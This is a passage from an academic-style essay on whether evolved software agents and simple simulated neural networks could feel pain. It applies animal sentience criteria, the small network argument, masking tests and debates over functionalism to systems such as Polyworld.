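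The inputs to the perception lobe include the drives, so a neuron could respond only when the creature is in pain and sees a particular object. Such a neuron would combine different kinds of information, whatever the lobe is called. Criterion 2 therefore keeps some meaning in software if we apply it to the flow of information and ignore the word "region".

### Is simulated damage damage?

All the criteria about harm assume that we know what counts as harm. A crushed claw harms a crab whether or not a biologist is scoring the crab's performance. To see whether an injury also harms an evolved agent regardless of its score, we can imagine removing the fitness function while the agent is alive and ask what the injury would still change.

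| System | What the injury would still change without a score |
|---|---|
| Acerbi and Parisi's organisms | Only the pain input, and the behaviour it causes |
| Polyworld | The agent would have less health-energy, attack less strongly and die if it ran out |
| Framsticks | The body would have a broken part, which could affect how it moves |
| Six-legged robot | A real leg would be missing or would not work |

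The case that Polyworld simulates damage is therefore stronger than the case for Acerbi and Parisi's program, especially because many Polyworld populations sustain themselves without a fitness function. The robot's damage is physical, but that does not make the robot more likely to feel anything.

Simulated damage is also unusually easy to undo. A user can save a program before an attack and restore that version afterward, which leaves the agent with no trace of the injury. But restoring the program does not cancel whatever the agent underwent during the attack, just as a patient who forgets a painful operation was still in pain during it.

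If a simulation stops for a year between two steps, the agent's state is the same before and after the pause, so the agent has no sign that time has passed. For criteria that involve delays, such as learning across a gap, researchers should therefore measure the delay in the agent's own time steps rather than clock time. Copying is harder to interpret. If a user runs the same attack on two identical copies of an agent, the result could be counted as two injured agents or as one calculation performed twice. The eight criteria don't cover this case because they were written for animals, which can't be copied exactly.

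### Does an agent have anything to lose?

One objection to all of these comparisons is that an evolved agent has nothing at stake. In a related proposal from 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio suggested building robots with vulnerable bodies, made partly from soft materials, that would have to keep their own condition within safe limits. They thought a machine that regulated itself this way could have something like feelings, because what happened to it would affect its survival.

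Polyworld's agents are a partial counterexample to this objection. An agent that loses all its health-energy dies, and the program stops updating its network. If the agent is a pattern of activity in a computer, as Yaeger thought, then it ends when that activity stops, even though the computer is unharmed, just as a crab can die without any harm to the sea.

However, the computer's electricity powers an agent's network, not its health-energy. The program removes an agent when its health-energy reaches zero because Yaeger wrote a rule to do so. An agent with 1 per cent of its energy left updates its neurons as reliably as a healthy one. In an animal, blood loss or starvation eventually makes the neurons fail, so these threats also endanger the system that responds to them.

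Sinmez and colleagues similarly distinguish a cleaning robot that returns to its charger from an organism whose metabolism, growth and repair keep it alive. They say the role of vulnerability and self-maintenance in feeling still needs investigation, and they do not claim that either is required.

A programmer could bring simulated agents closer to the animal case. In Creatures, for example, a gene could place a receptor in the brain that weakens the neurons' responses when a chemical representing energy runs low. Starvation would then impair a creature's thinking as well as bring it closer to death. The network's own functioning would depend on simulated energy, though someone who believes feeling requires living tissue would still not accept this as the right kind of vulnerability.

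## Are the tests too easy to pass?

A single neuron that adds a damage signal to a food signal makes motivational trade-offs in a formal sense. If such a simple mechanism can meet a criterion as worded, meeting it may be poor evidence of feeling, in crabs as well as in software. Critics of research on animal pain have made this argument using examples of robots, networks of two or three neurons, and rats that have lost most of their brains.

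### Robots that act hurt

Shelley Adamo, a biologist who studies insect behaviour, points out that robots already do much of what researchers count as evidence of feeling in insects (*Do insects feel pain?*, 2016; *Is it pain if it does not hurt?*, 2019). One robot accepted both good and poor food when it was safe, but only good food when it detected signs of a predator. Another, a robotic rat programmed to feel "discomfort" when wet, learned to find its way through a water maze. Characters in the video game *Fallout 4* limp and guard their wounds.

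Adamo also describes something similar to "learned helplessness" in a cockroach leg attached to a cluster of about 1,000 neurons. Dogs show learned helplessness when, after shocks they could not escape, they are slow to learn that they can escape new ones. Psychologists have used this as a model of depression. Adamo concludes that either 1,000 neurons can be depressed or learned helplessness does not require any subjective experience.

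She also argues that if a circuit without feeling can produce the same behaviour using less energy, natural selection should favour it. A fruit fly's brain has about 100,000 neurons, so even 100 extra neurons for feeling pain would increase its energy use by 0.1 per cent. The argument would also apply to Polyworld's agents, which use energy for every neuron and connection. But it assumes that feeling needs neurons beyond those that produce the behaviour. If feeling is part of how a network selects its response to harm, leaving it out would not save energy.

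The argument from robots also assumes that the robots feel nothing. Most people would grant this in a discussion of insects. But evolved agents are the same kind of system as the robots, so applying the argument to them assumes what it is supposed to show.

### The small network argument

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, criticise theories of consciousness rather than tests for animals. For each theory they consider, they describe a tiny network that has everything the theory requires but that hardly anyone would call conscious:

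- If recurrent processing is enough for consciousness, two neurons that connect to each other are conscious.
- If neurons firing in synchrony are enough, three of them will do.
- If a competition between neurons with a stable winner is enough, it takes seven: three competitors, three inputs and one neuron that controls vigilance.
- If a loop of perception and action is enough, a thermostat qualifies, and two neurons can model it.

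Adding requirements does not make the tests much harder to pass. A system can meet a requirement for attention with one extra input from a second small group of neurons. Requiring more neurons would not help either, because a chain of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its neighbours, seems no more likely to be conscious than a chain of three.

Herzog and colleagues show that nine neurons in three weakly linked clusters can satisfy one well-known measure of complexity, even though complexity looks like a more promising test. Each neuron has many possible states, each written as a string of binary digits. The three neurons in a cluster set the first digit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, the next in 50, the next in 25, and so on. They can therefore reach the same string, whatever its length, within 200 milliseconds, which gives the network a high score.

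Herzog and colleagues conclude that recurrence, attention and complexity may be necessary for consciousness but are not sufficient. Birch and colleagues never claimed that meeting a criterion is sufficient for sentience, so the argument does not refute them. It does rule out inferring feeling directly from a feature such as integration or learning. Its weak point is that Herzog and colleagues rely on the reader to agree that the tiny networks lack consciousness, without showing it.

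### A one-neuron controller

The same kind of construction works for the eight criteria. Imagine a simulated creature with a food sensor, a damage sensor, a light sensor and one neuron that adds up their signals:

$$u = 4f - 3d + w\,l$$

Here $f$ is the smell of food, from 0 to 1. The damage signal $d$ stays at 0 until pressure on the body becomes harmful and then rises to 1, and $l$ is 1 when a light is on and 0 otherwise. The creature approaches the food if $u$ is positive and backs away if it is negative. The weight $w$ starts at 0 and can fall to −3. It is the only connection that changes:

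$$\Delta w = -0.5\,d\,l$$

| Situation | $u$ | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Weak smell of food (0.5), no damage | 2 | Approaches |
| Weak smell of food, full damage | −1 | Backs away |
| Strong smell of food (1), full damage | 1 | Approaches |
| Weak smell of food, light on for the first time | 2 | Approaches |
| The same, after six steps of light together with full damage | −1 | Backs away |

The controller has parts that are relevant to six of the criteria. Whether it meets criterion 2, integrative brain regions, depends only on whether a single neuron can count as a region. It also does surprisingly well on the other five:

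| Criterion | Wording it meets | Wording it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1: nociceptors | Has a receptor for noxious stimuli, which does not respond to harmless pressure | None |
| 3: integrated nociception | A connection runs from the receptor to a place where different senses meet | "Brain regions", if a region must be more than one neuron |
| 5: motivational trade-offs | Endures damage for a large reward but not for a small one, on a single scale | Enough flexibility to suggest central processing |
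| 6: flexible self-protection | Responds to the same injury differently depending on the food | Tending or guarding a wound, and any sign of where it is |
| 7: associative learning | Links the light to damage, and only if the two occur together | None in the 2021 version, though it cannot manage trace conditioning or reversal learning |

A strict reader would credit the creature with criteria 1 and 7. Spiny lobsters also met two criteria in 2021, and the official label for that is "some" evidence of sentience. A lenient reader who accepts one neuron as a brain region would add criteria 2, 3 and 5, for a total of five. True crabs also met five, and the label for that is "strong" evidence. The creature's whole controller fits in two equations, so there is no doubt about what it can do.

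Acerbi and Parisi's organisms failed criterion 3 because their damage signal combined with the food signal only at the outputs. One could make the same objection here, but adding a neuron between the summing neuron and the motor would answer it, changing the verdict without changing the behaviour. Criterion 3 clearly depends on a "region" being much bigger than a single neuron, as it is in any animal that Birch and colleagues assessed.

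### Rats without a forebrain

Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, rely less on intuition about imaginary systems. They collected experiments on living subjects that presumably feel nothing: plants and single-celled organisms, spinal cords cut off from the brain, mammals and birds without a forebrain ("decerebrate" animals), and people who are asleep, anaesthetised or unaware of a stimulus. If these subjects can make a response, the response does not require feeling. Their results bear on four of the criteria:

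| Criterion | What presumably unfeeling subjects do |
|---|---|
| 4: response to analgesics | Morphine weakens tail withdrawal in decerebrate rats and in rats with severed spinal cords. Lidocaine weakens a mimosa plant's response to a lit match. |
| 5: motivational trade-offs | Decerebrate rats respond more to sugar when they have gone without food, though this involves no harm. |
| 6: flexible self-protection | Decerebrate rats turn to an injured spot and lick or bite it. |
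| 7: associative learning | Spinal cords learn that a cue predicts a shock. Decerebrate cats learn which of two tones predicts a shock, and relearn when the tones swap roles. Decerebrate guinea pigs and sleeping people can manage trace conditioning. |

A sceptic could say that a fish might do all of this and be "no more sentient than a potato". The last row is especially damaging to the tests, because researchers had regarded trace conditioning and reversal learning as more convincing evidence of sentience than other kinds of learning.

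Some of the evidence from animals still counts, because it shows responses that outlast the harm. A decerebrate rat goes back to grooming as soon as the harm stops, but glass prawns rubbed a treated antenna for a long time, and hermit crabs were still more inclined to inspect other shells a day after a shock. The comparison with decerebrate rats also assumes that mammals need a forebrain to feel. Adamo cites Bjorn Merker's argument that brain regions below the cortex are enough for experience, and someone who agrees with Merker may be less sure that a decerebrate rat feels nothing.

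Mason and Lavery also looked for things their subjects cannot do. People with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. They can still open their fingers to the right width to grasp an object there, but not if they must wait two seconds after it appears. Decerebrate rats could not learn to climb onto a platform to escape from water, although rats that had lost only the cortex could. Mason and Lavery therefore suggest that working memory and learning entirely new actions may be better tests.

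These would be poor tests of sentience in software. A simulated neuron with a connection to itself can hold a signal for as long as the programmer chooses, and Kanagawa and Doya's simulated prey learn all their movements from scratch. Mason and Lavery's method identifies tasks that a vertebrate nervous system cannot do when parts of it are missing or consciousness is absent, but the same tasks may be easy for a program for reasons unrelated to feeling.

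### Combining weak evidence

Defenders of the criteria can accept most of this criticism, because they make a weaker claim than the one the critics refute. Elwood (2021) argues in *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* that the animals' responses go beyond reflexes and involve central processing, but concludes only that pain is a distinct possibility. Crump and colleagues weigh the criteria jointly, so sentient animals only have to meet each criterion more often than other animals do.

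Suppose that an animal has a 10 per cent chance of being sentient before anyone tests it, and that sentient animals are twice as likely as non-sentient ones to meet each criterion. Meeting five criteria doubles the odds five times, from 1:9 to 32:9, or a probability of about 78 per cent.

This calculation treats the five results as independent evidence, but in the paper controller one neuron is responsible for criteria 2, 3 and 5. If the five results together were no stronger evidence than one of them, the odds would rise only to 2:9, or about 18 per cent. Even if the results are independent, someone who starts by giving a one-neuron network a one-in-a-million chance of feeling should raise that only to about 32 in a million after it meets five criteria.

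The numbers are invented, but there is a good reason to start with a higher one for a crab than for the controller. Dung (2022), in *Assessing tests of animal consciousness*, explains that animals share ancestry and biology with humans, which makes it more likely that similar behaviour has similar causes. So he does not count it heavily against an animal test if someone can design an unconscious machine to pass it. Evolved agents do not share that ancestry, so we need stronger evidence from the tests themselves.

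### The theory-light approach

Dung also thinks some tests are too weak even for animals. If people sometimes do something unconsciously, an unconscious cause explains it just as simply when an animal does it. A good test should therefore use a behaviour that humans can't perform without consciousness, or that they perform measurably better with it.

In 2022 Birch proposed a "theory-light" approach to finding such behaviours. It assumes only that consciously perceiving a stimulus helps with a cluster of abilities, whatever consciousness turns out to be. According to Faunalytics' *How Should We Go About Looking For Invertebrate Consciousness?*, his examples are trace conditioning, rapid reversal learning and cross-modal learning, which links information from different senses. Bees appear to have all three abilities.

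Researchers would then try to suppress the cluster by masking. In backward masking, a second image follows a brief first image almost at once, and people report not seeing the first, which they would have seen on its own. If masking removes all three abilities in a bee but leaves simpler responses intact, conscious perception is a plausible common cause of the abilities. When Birch made the proposal, nobody knew whether masking affects these abilities in bees.

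Dung recommends both masking and looking for correlations between abilities. He is most impressed by an experiment in which a cue always appeared on the opposite side of a screen from the target that followed. When the cue lasted 250 milliseconds, people and rhesus monkeys learned to use it and found the target faster. When it lasted only 17 or 33 milliseconds, it slowed them down, and the people said they had not seen it. But a shorter cue is also a weaker signal, so Dung suggests repeating the experiment with cues of equal length, some of them masked. Masking also seems to work in rats, so the method is not limited to primates.

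### Masking an evolved network

No published study appears to have tried masking in an evolved agent, though the procedure would be easy. In Polyworld, for example, an experimenter could put a blue patch in an agent's visual input for one time step and a different pattern in the same place on the next. Agents without memory, such as those in the large grid world, could not be tested this way because their networks keep no trace of the patch once it has gone.

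Interpreting the result would be harder. An experimenter can ask people which images they saw and choose the timing accordingly. An evolved agent cannot report anything, so the experimenter would have to vary the interval between patch and mask and check whether different abilities fail at the same interval.

Even then, a very small network could pass. Suppose we add a memory neuron to the paper controller. The neuron receives the light signal and keeps half its activity from one step to the next. Its connection to the summing neuron replaces the direct one from the light sensor and weakens when the memory neuron is active during damage. After a one-step flash, the memory neuron's activity is 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. Damage two steps after the flash therefore still weakens the connection, so the creature can learn through trace conditioning to back away from the light.

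Suppose the mask is a second pattern that subtracts 1 from the memory neuron's activity one step after the flash. The neuron's activity goes from 1 to −0.5, then to −0.25. If only positive activity counts for learning, the creature learns nothing. Any other ability that used the same memory would also fail, but the immediate response to damage would survive because it bypasses the memory neuron. This two-neuron network would therefore show the pattern Birch is looking for.

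An experimenter could guard against this by choosing abilities that depend on different parts of the network and checking whether masking still affects them together. But that could also exclude real cases of consciousness, because on some theories consciousness is itself a shared store of information that many abilities draw on. The memory neuron is a very small example of such a store. The small network argument therefore applies to the stricter test too, although a two-neuron network would not also reproduce the monkeys' opposite responses to long and short cues unless someone designed it to.

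### Could a tiny network feel a little?

According to Herzog and colleagues, the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, who links consciousness to recurrent processing, holds that each small network has an almost vanishing degree of consciousness. The critics treat this conclusion as absurd, but Lamme accepts it, so the two-neuron network is not a counterexample to his theory. The original paper controller has no loops, so Lamme's theory gives no reason to think that it feels anything, however many criteria it meets. The version with a memory neuron does have a loop, though only from one neuron to itself.

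Consciousness could plausibly come in degrees. Mason and Lavery note that people seem to lose it gradually as they fall asleep or go under anaesthesia, and they suggest that species might also differ by degrees.

Herzog and colleagues object that it is hard to say how small consciousnesses would combine. If two separate three-neuron networks were each slightly conscious, connecting them might merge the two consciousnesses, leave them separate, or create more in new groups of neurons. A human brain contains a huge number of small recurrent circuits, so Lamme would need to explain why a person seems to have one consciousness rather than millions. This is a serious gap in the theory, but it does not show that a small network on its own feels nothing.

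If Lamme is right, the question is how much evolved agents feel, and counting the criteria they meet does not answer it. The one-neuron controller can meet as many criteria as a crab on a lenient count, but nobody would conclude that it feels as much.

### What divides the responses

These three claims cannot all be true: the paper controller passes several of the tests, passing them is good evidence of feeling in any system, and the controller almost certainly feels nothing. Adamo denies that such tests are good evidence, even in animals, and so do Mason and Lavery. Adamo thinks it unlikely that insects feel pain, while Mason and Lavery are unsure about fish and treat them as sentient to be safe. Dung, like Crump and colleagues, can hold that the tests are good evidence in animals but much weaker evidence in systems unrelated to us. Lamme doubts that simple networks with loops feel nothing.

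The disagreement is therefore partly about how far evidence from animals applies to other systems, and partly about how anyone could know that a simple network has no feelings. Experiments could help with the first question by showing which abilities humans lose when they are unaware of a stimulus. They cannot settle the second in the same way, because a network of two neurons cannot report whether it feels anything.

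## Does having evolved make the evidence stronger?

The one-neuron controller is easy to dismiss because every part of it was designed to pass a test. Evolved agents seem different. For example, nobody programmed Polyworld's agents to flee from attackers, but some of them did. Perhaps a marker of feeling should count for more when it appears in a system that nobody designed to show it.

### The gaming problem

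A system may show a marker of sentience only because someone built or trained it to, in which case the marker loses its value as evidence. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem. For example, Yaeger and his colleagues bred Polyworld agents for neural complexity, and the agents had that complexity without the abilities that made it interesting as a marker.

Dung, who had earlier assessed tests for animals, argues in later work that passing a good behavioural test can support the view that a machine is conscious, as long as nobody built that machine to fit the test. A clever programmer could build a different machine that passes almost any test without feeling anything, but Dung doesn't think this makes the tests useless for machines. He compares purpose-built machines to ad hoc hypotheses in science. A theory gains a lot of support if it correctly predicts something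 new, but little if its author has just adjusted it to fit a known result.

Suppose that a response nobody selects for evolves in 80 per cent of populations that can feel and 20 per cent of those that cannot. Seeing the response then multiplies the odds that a population can feel by four. But if an experimenter keeps selecting for the response until it appears, nearly every population of either kind will show it, and seeing it will hardly change the odds.

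Meeting Dung's condition removes only one reason to distrust a result, because the test itself may still be poor. Nobody builds thermostats to pass tests of consciousness, but a thermostat still passes a test that requires only a loop of perception and action. For machines, Dung recommends masking and the experiment with long and short cues. Nobody appears to have tried the cue experiment on an evolved agent either.

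### What the experimenters specified

An agent can be purpose-built for one test and not for another. Dung lists several signs that an agent was built for a particular test: the designer wanted it to pass, it has built-in knowledge that helps with little else, its training closely resembled the test, or there would be no reason to suspect consciousness if it had failed. An agent whose success surprised its designer, or that is older than the test, is less likely to have been built for it. None of these signs is decisive, and Dung thinks the evidence gets stronger by degrees as an agent becomes less tailored to the test.

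A digital creature's age is a poor guide to whether its designers selected for behaviour that now counts as evidence of sentience. Both Polyworld and Acerbi and Parisi's organisms are older than the eight criteria of 2021, so nobody could have built them to meet that list. But Acerbi and Parisi penalised movement during damage, which selected directly for resting when damaged, even though they were not testing for sentience.

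| System | What the experimenters specified | What they left to evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Polyworld | Attacks that drain energy, and attackers that turn red | Whether agents flee or fight back |
| Khepera homing robot | A battery, a charger, and points for speed and for keeping away from walls | Whether the robot returns to the charger |
| Organisms with a pain unit | The pain input and the penalty for moving | How strongly pain blocks movement and, in the second simulation, how noisy the signal is |
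| Pacella and colleagues' robots | A task modelled on threat conditioning, with points for correct choices | How the robots find out which kind of trial they are in |
| Soltoggio and colleagues' agents | A maze in which the larger reward moves | The wiring that lets an agent relearn |
| Kanagawa and Doya's prey | The learning method and the four parts of the reward | Whether being near a predator counts for or against an agent |

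The agents that do best on learning mostly come from experiments that selected for learning. Soltoggio and colleagues' agents could not have scored well without finding the reward again after it moved, so their reversal learning is unsurprising. Learning is also unsurprising in the circuits that Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer evolved to learn which smells meant food. Polyworld was much less tailored to produce fleeing, but fleeing alone does not meet any of the eight criteria.

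Kanagawa and Doya's prey are the best compromise. The researchers built in the prey's ability to learn from rewards, but not an aversion to predators. Fear of predators evolved in three of the five standard runs, while in the other two most prey evolved the opposite, so the fear is a result of evolution rather than something the researchers designed.

Natural selection may favor a response even when no experimenter selects for it. An agent that flees an attacker lives longer whether or not it feels anything, so fleeing should evolve about as often in populations without feeling as in populations with it. In the example above, both percentages would be high, so the odds would barely change. The same is true of animals, since guarding a wound helps a crab whether or not the wound hurts. An evolutionary origin therefore doesn't make this evidence any stronger for crabs than for Polyworld's agents.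 The case for crabs is stronger for other reasons, such as their larger brains and the ancestry they share with us.

It is also unclear why an agent's history should matter once we know how the agent works. Dung says that two machines with the same structure and functions are equally natural, even if their designers had different reasons for building them. By this standard, an exact copy of an evolved Polyworld network, built by hand, would be just as good a test subject as the original. Having evolved is then only a clue that a network does more than produce the marker. That clue is useful for a large network that nobody understands, but it adds almost nothing for Acerbi and Parisi's organisms, whose ten connections are easy to inspect.

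### Why feeling might evolve

Selection could also matter if feeling pain does something for an animal that an unfelt signal could not. Agents that evolve under similar pressures might then come to feel pain too.

*The social origins of consciousness* recounts William James's argument that feelings affect behaviour. Things that are good for the body tend to feel good, and things that harm it tend to feel bad. An animal that enjoyed suffocating might keep its head under water and drown. If feelings had no effect on behaviour, selection could not have produced this pattern, and burns could just as easily feel pleasant. *The value of consciousness* develops this into a theory that experience first evolved to signal to a creature roughly how good or bad a state is for its survival and reproduction.

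A similar match evolved in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, where the prey evolved a positive reward for pits because pits were worth the risk on average. The reward came to match the benefit because it affected what the agents learned. James's argument shows that something that affects behaviour must explain the match, but it need not be a feeling, since a number in a reward function can also affect behaviour.

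The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom *Phenomenal consciousness* quotes, doubted that feelings have any special job at all. As far as anybody knows, he wrote, our minds could do everything they do just as well without being conscious. *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* distinguishes three possibilities, which have different consequences for evolved agents:

| What consciousness is | What follows for an evolved agent |
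|---|---|
| An adaptation in its own right | Similar pressures might produce it, if nothing unfelt can do the same work |
| An inseparable part of some other adaptation | An agent with that adaptation has it too |
| A useless by-product | The usefulness of a behaviour is no reason to expect it |

The special work of feeling may be quick adjustment. Lacalli (2024), in *The function(s) of consciousness*, argues that consciousness lets an animal change preprogrammed behaviour in real time, where evolution would need generations. Agents in Soltoggio and colleagues' maze needed to adjust quickly because the reward moved within their lifetimes. They evolved neurons that control how fast connections change. Unless those neurons produce feeling, the need to adjust quickly was not enough to require it.

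### Feeling as priority

A nervous system cannot respond to all its inputs at once, so Acerbi and Parisi suggest that felt states "speak louder" than other inputs. Their simulation included a minimal version of this competition, in which an organism had to ignore food while it was damaged. But a single strongly negative connection was enough to make the pain signal prevail. Either that connection produces a feeling, which few people would accept, or an input can take priority without being felt.

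They also suggest that pain helps animals anticipate harm, because animals that try to avoid pain also avoid injuries that have not happened yet. Animals can learn to find a harmless signal distressing because it comes before something worse. Anticipation was useless to their organisms, because damage struck at random and nothing they did could prevent it. In a version where certain places caused damage, and those places changed between lifetimes, anticipation would at least be worth evolving.

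### Pain as the cost of acting

Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman give a different account in *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain*. They begin with the fact that a warning signal can work without being painful. A self-driving car, for example, can learn to avoid danger from a suitable reward function. Even working out which action caused an injury requires only information. They therefore look for a function that the feeling of pain itself could serve.

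They find one in the theory of honest signalling. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can afford, so peahens can rely on it as a sign of quality. Chicks that beg loudly for food use up energy, which makes it costly to exaggerate their hunger. Kolodny and colleagues think that something similar happens inside a single brain:

1. Several processes, which they call actors, promote different plans. When someone reaches into a thorny bush for blackberries, one actor might promote pushing on and another pulling back.
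2. Each actor has a store of confidence, which depends on how its plans have turned out before.
3. To get control of the body, an actor has to pay a cost in advance. The cost is the same for every actor, but only the more confident ones can afford it.
4. Another process, the critic, assesses the result, and the actor gains or loses confidence.

In this account, pain is paying the cost. Suppose the cost is 5 and the actor for pushing on has a store of 8. It pays and has 3 left. If the berries are good, it gains 7, which brings it to 10, and it can easily bid again. If the berries are sour, it loses another 2, which leaves it with 1, and it must wait until the cost is much lower. Actors that are often overconfident therefore lose their influence.

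The two accounts differ in how pain should affect a decision. In the first, pain gives priority to the signal of harm, so more pain should make an animal more likely to stop whatever is hurting it. In the second, pain counts against every plan, so it should favour the plan the animal is most confident in, even when that plan means enduring more pain. Someone holding a hot cooking pot may carry it to the stove because dropping it would be worse. This example fits the second account well, but the first can also explain it if another input is stronger than the pain.

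Kolodny and colleagues suggest that the actors are loops of connections between the cortex and deeper parts of the brain, of which anatomists have identified about 50 in mice. They predict that these loops keep a record of confidence separate from the record of reward, and that pain depletes it, which can be tested in animals. But they concede that the scheme need not work better than wiring the critic to suppress the actor at fault. It may have evolved by chance and then become impossible to lose. If so, there is no reason to expect other lineages, let alone simulated ones, to evolve the same scheme. The scheme also doesn't explain why the loss of confidence should be felt, so they rely on a separate theory that identifies experience with certain patterns of change in a system.

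None of the simulations contains the competition that this account needs. Polyworld comes closest to having bids that use up energy, since every behaviour uses energy in proportion to the activity of its output neuron. But all seven outputs draw on the same energy stores, so one output cannot run out while another still has plenty. An experimenter could instead evolve agents with several small controllers, each with its own energy store, and let the genes set how much energy a bid uses, starting from zero. If bids regularly evolved to use energy, that would be good evidence that this kind of bidding is useful. It would be a mistake to set the amount by hand, because the agents would then have this supposed mechanism of pain only because the experimenter put it there.

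### Unconscious and nonconscious

Even a marker that nobody selected for has to indicate sentience rather than something else. Researchers find many markers by comparing what people can do when they are aware of a stimulus with what they can do when they are not. Browning and Veit (2020), in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness*, see two problems with using these markers beyond humans.

Browning and Veit first raise what they call the indicator validity problem. Experiments on people can only compare conscious processes with unconscious ones, which happen outside awareness in a being that is otherwise conscious. To judge a Polyworld agent, we need to tell conscious processes from nonconscious ones, which happen in something that has no consciousness at all. They compare this to looking for signs of life by studying living and dead animals. Dead animals decompose and living ones do not,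 but it would be wrong to conclude that a rock is alive because it isn't decomposing.

Mistakes are possible in both directions. A task that people can do only with awareness may not require it in a system that works differently, and some tasks that people do without awareness may still depend on consciousness. A driver may get home with no memory of the journey, but perhaps only because they once learned to drive with full attention. Finding several markers doesn't help much, because most rest on the same comparison with people and could all be wrong together.

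Browning and Veit's second problem is extrapolation, because even a marker that works perfectly in humans might not work in other species. They see three reasons to trust it in other animals anyway: similar anatomy, common ancestors and similar selection pressures. These reasons are weaker for animals more distant from us, and they think none of them applies to machines.

Evolved agents are an awkward case because they do have a history of selection. Polyworld's agents had to find food, find mates and survive attacks, as our ancestors did, though in a far simpler world. The third reason therefore applies to them to some extent, but it supports only a limited conclusion. Similar pressures make similar behaviour likely, but the mechanism behind it may not be similar enough to involve feeling. Birds and insects, for example, both evolved wings, which are built quite differently.

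### Consciousness as a natural kind

Bayne, Seth and colleagues, in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, propose a way to extend tests gradually from humans to more distant systems. They treat consciousness as a natural kind, a category that reflects how the world is organised and not just how people like to sort it. Gold is a standard example. Samples of gold are yellowish and easy to shape, and chemists discovered that they share an atomic number, which explains why these properties occur together. If consciousness is a natural kind, its signs should also occur together for a shared reason. Researchers could look for that reason as follows:

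1. They give several tests to healthy adults, who can say what they experience, and check which tests agree.
2. They give the same tests to a nearby group, such as babies or closely related animals, and add new tests that suit that group.
3. They put more trust in the tests that continue to agree and less in the others, and revise their earlier conclusions if necessary.
4. They move on to a more distant group and repeat the process.

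The strategy resembles the way people developed thermometers. They first judged thermometers by their own sense of hot and cold, but later used better thermometers to correct that sense. The strategy also allows for the possibility that a test works in one group but not in another. Bayne and colleagues point out that following commands may be very good evidence of consciousness in a patient with a brain injury, but not in an AI system.

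Brown, Paul and Birch accept the strategy in their published reply, *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, but object to where it seems to start. A chart by Bayne and colleagues gave them the impression that researchers should study coma patients and AI before most animals, which they call a "massive misstep". Animals are especially useful for finding out which signs occur together because researchers can give many different tests to many species at different ages. Bayne, Seth and colleagues answer in *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy* that they never meant to leave animals until last, and that the chart showed which tests researchers could use on each group, not the order in which to study them. They still think healthy human adults should come first, because scientists learned to connect signs such as rapid eye movements with dreaming only by asking people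 about their dreams.

The two sides disagree less than their letters suggest. Brown and colleagues make a good case for including a wide range of animals early, and nobody in the exchange argues for starting with software. Bayne and colleagues place AI clearly further from humans than babies, patients or closely related animals. Under this method, researchers should not draw conclusions from Polyworld until they have checked the tests on many kinds of animals.

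Rejecting a test because evolved agents pass it may be circular. The philosopher Liz Irvine rejects a test of motivational trade-offs because the nematode worm *C. elegans* passes it and she thinks the worm is too simple to be conscious. Negro and Mudrik, in *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*, warn that this kind of reasoning can assume an answer to the question the test is supposed to help with. They would rely on intuition only in obvious cases, such as shoes and socks. Acerbi and Parisi's organisms may be an equally obvious case, but a Polyworld network with 200 neurons is harder to judge.

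Evolved agents could still help explain why certain abilities occur together. An experimenter could select many populations for trace conditioning alone, then test them for reversal learning and for learning across different senses. If the other two abilities regularly appeared, gaming could not easily explain them, since nobody had selected for them. The experimenter could then look inside the networks for the shared cause, which is much harder to do in a bee. The cause might be as simple as a memory neuron, which would mean that the abilities can occur together for reasons unrelated to feeling.

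Negro and Mudrik also require more than similar behaviour when researchers extend conclusions about consciousness from one kind of system to another. Scientists discovered that sound travels in waves by noticing that it resembled water waves in ways that wave motion would explain. Similarly, an agent should resemble a conscious animal in features that help to explain consciousness or that consciousness would explain. Fleeing is not specific enough, because too many mechanisms that involve no feeling can produce it.

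### Does feeling need a living body?

All of this assumes that software could in principle feel something. Functionalists think it could, because they define a mental state by what it does, not by what it is made of. On their view, pain is whatever state injury typically causes and that affects attention, learning and choice.

In *Consciousness without biology*, Dung uses a thought experiment to defend the possibility of conscious machines. It involves a silicon-based machine with a human-looking body and the same overall mental organisation as a human, so that it remembers, reasons and reacts to injury as a person would. Dung argues that anyone who lived alongside it would be as sure that it was conscious as they are about their neighbours. He argues that scientists would eventually agree, because the machine would see and report things as well as people do, and scientists rely on such abilities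 when they study consciousness in humans. He thinks that if we can already predict that conclusion, we should accept now that conscious machines are possible.

The weak point is the step from what people would believe to what is true. People might be just as sure that a perfect imitation was sentient, even if it felt nothing. Ned Block's well-known objection to functionalism relies on the opposite intuition. He imagined the population of China passing messages to one another in the same pattern as a brain's neurons, and thought it absurd that the whole country would have a mind. Functionalists have to accept that it might have one or explain what it lacks.

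Others think consciousness depends on biology. Dung counts the neuroscientist Anil Seth among those who tie it to detailed biological functions, which could include metabolism or the particular chemistry of the brain. A stricter view also requires living material. The best argument for these views is that every being we are sure is conscious is also alive. Human brains have both the functional organisation and the living tissue, so experiments on humans cannot easily show that the organisation is enough. Many basic feelings, such as hunger, thirst and breathlessness, also concern the needs of a living body.

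If the biological views are right, no result from these simulations could be evidence of feeling, however the agents evolved. Polyworld's energy stores would not count as a metabolism, since the program only adds to and subtracts from two numbers. Results from a six-legged robot with a broken leg would not be evidence either, because its body is physical but not alive. The same tests could still provide evidence of feeling in crabs, which have living bodies.

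If functionalism is true, evolved agents could feel, but that gives little reason to think the existing ones do. Dung's thought experiment involves a machine with the whole organisation of a human mind, and a network that turns a damage signal into a halt shares almost none of that organisation. Functionalists still need to say how much of it is enough. Negro and Mudrik describe one attempt, a list of indicators for AI that Butlin and colleagues drew up in 2023 from functionalist theories of consciousness. On this approach, the more indicators a system has, the more likely it is to be conscious. Researchers could apply the list directly to an evolved network, since its wiring is known. But one of the theories behind the list concerns recurrent processing, so the small network argument applies here too, unless the list sets a minimum size or complexity for the loops.
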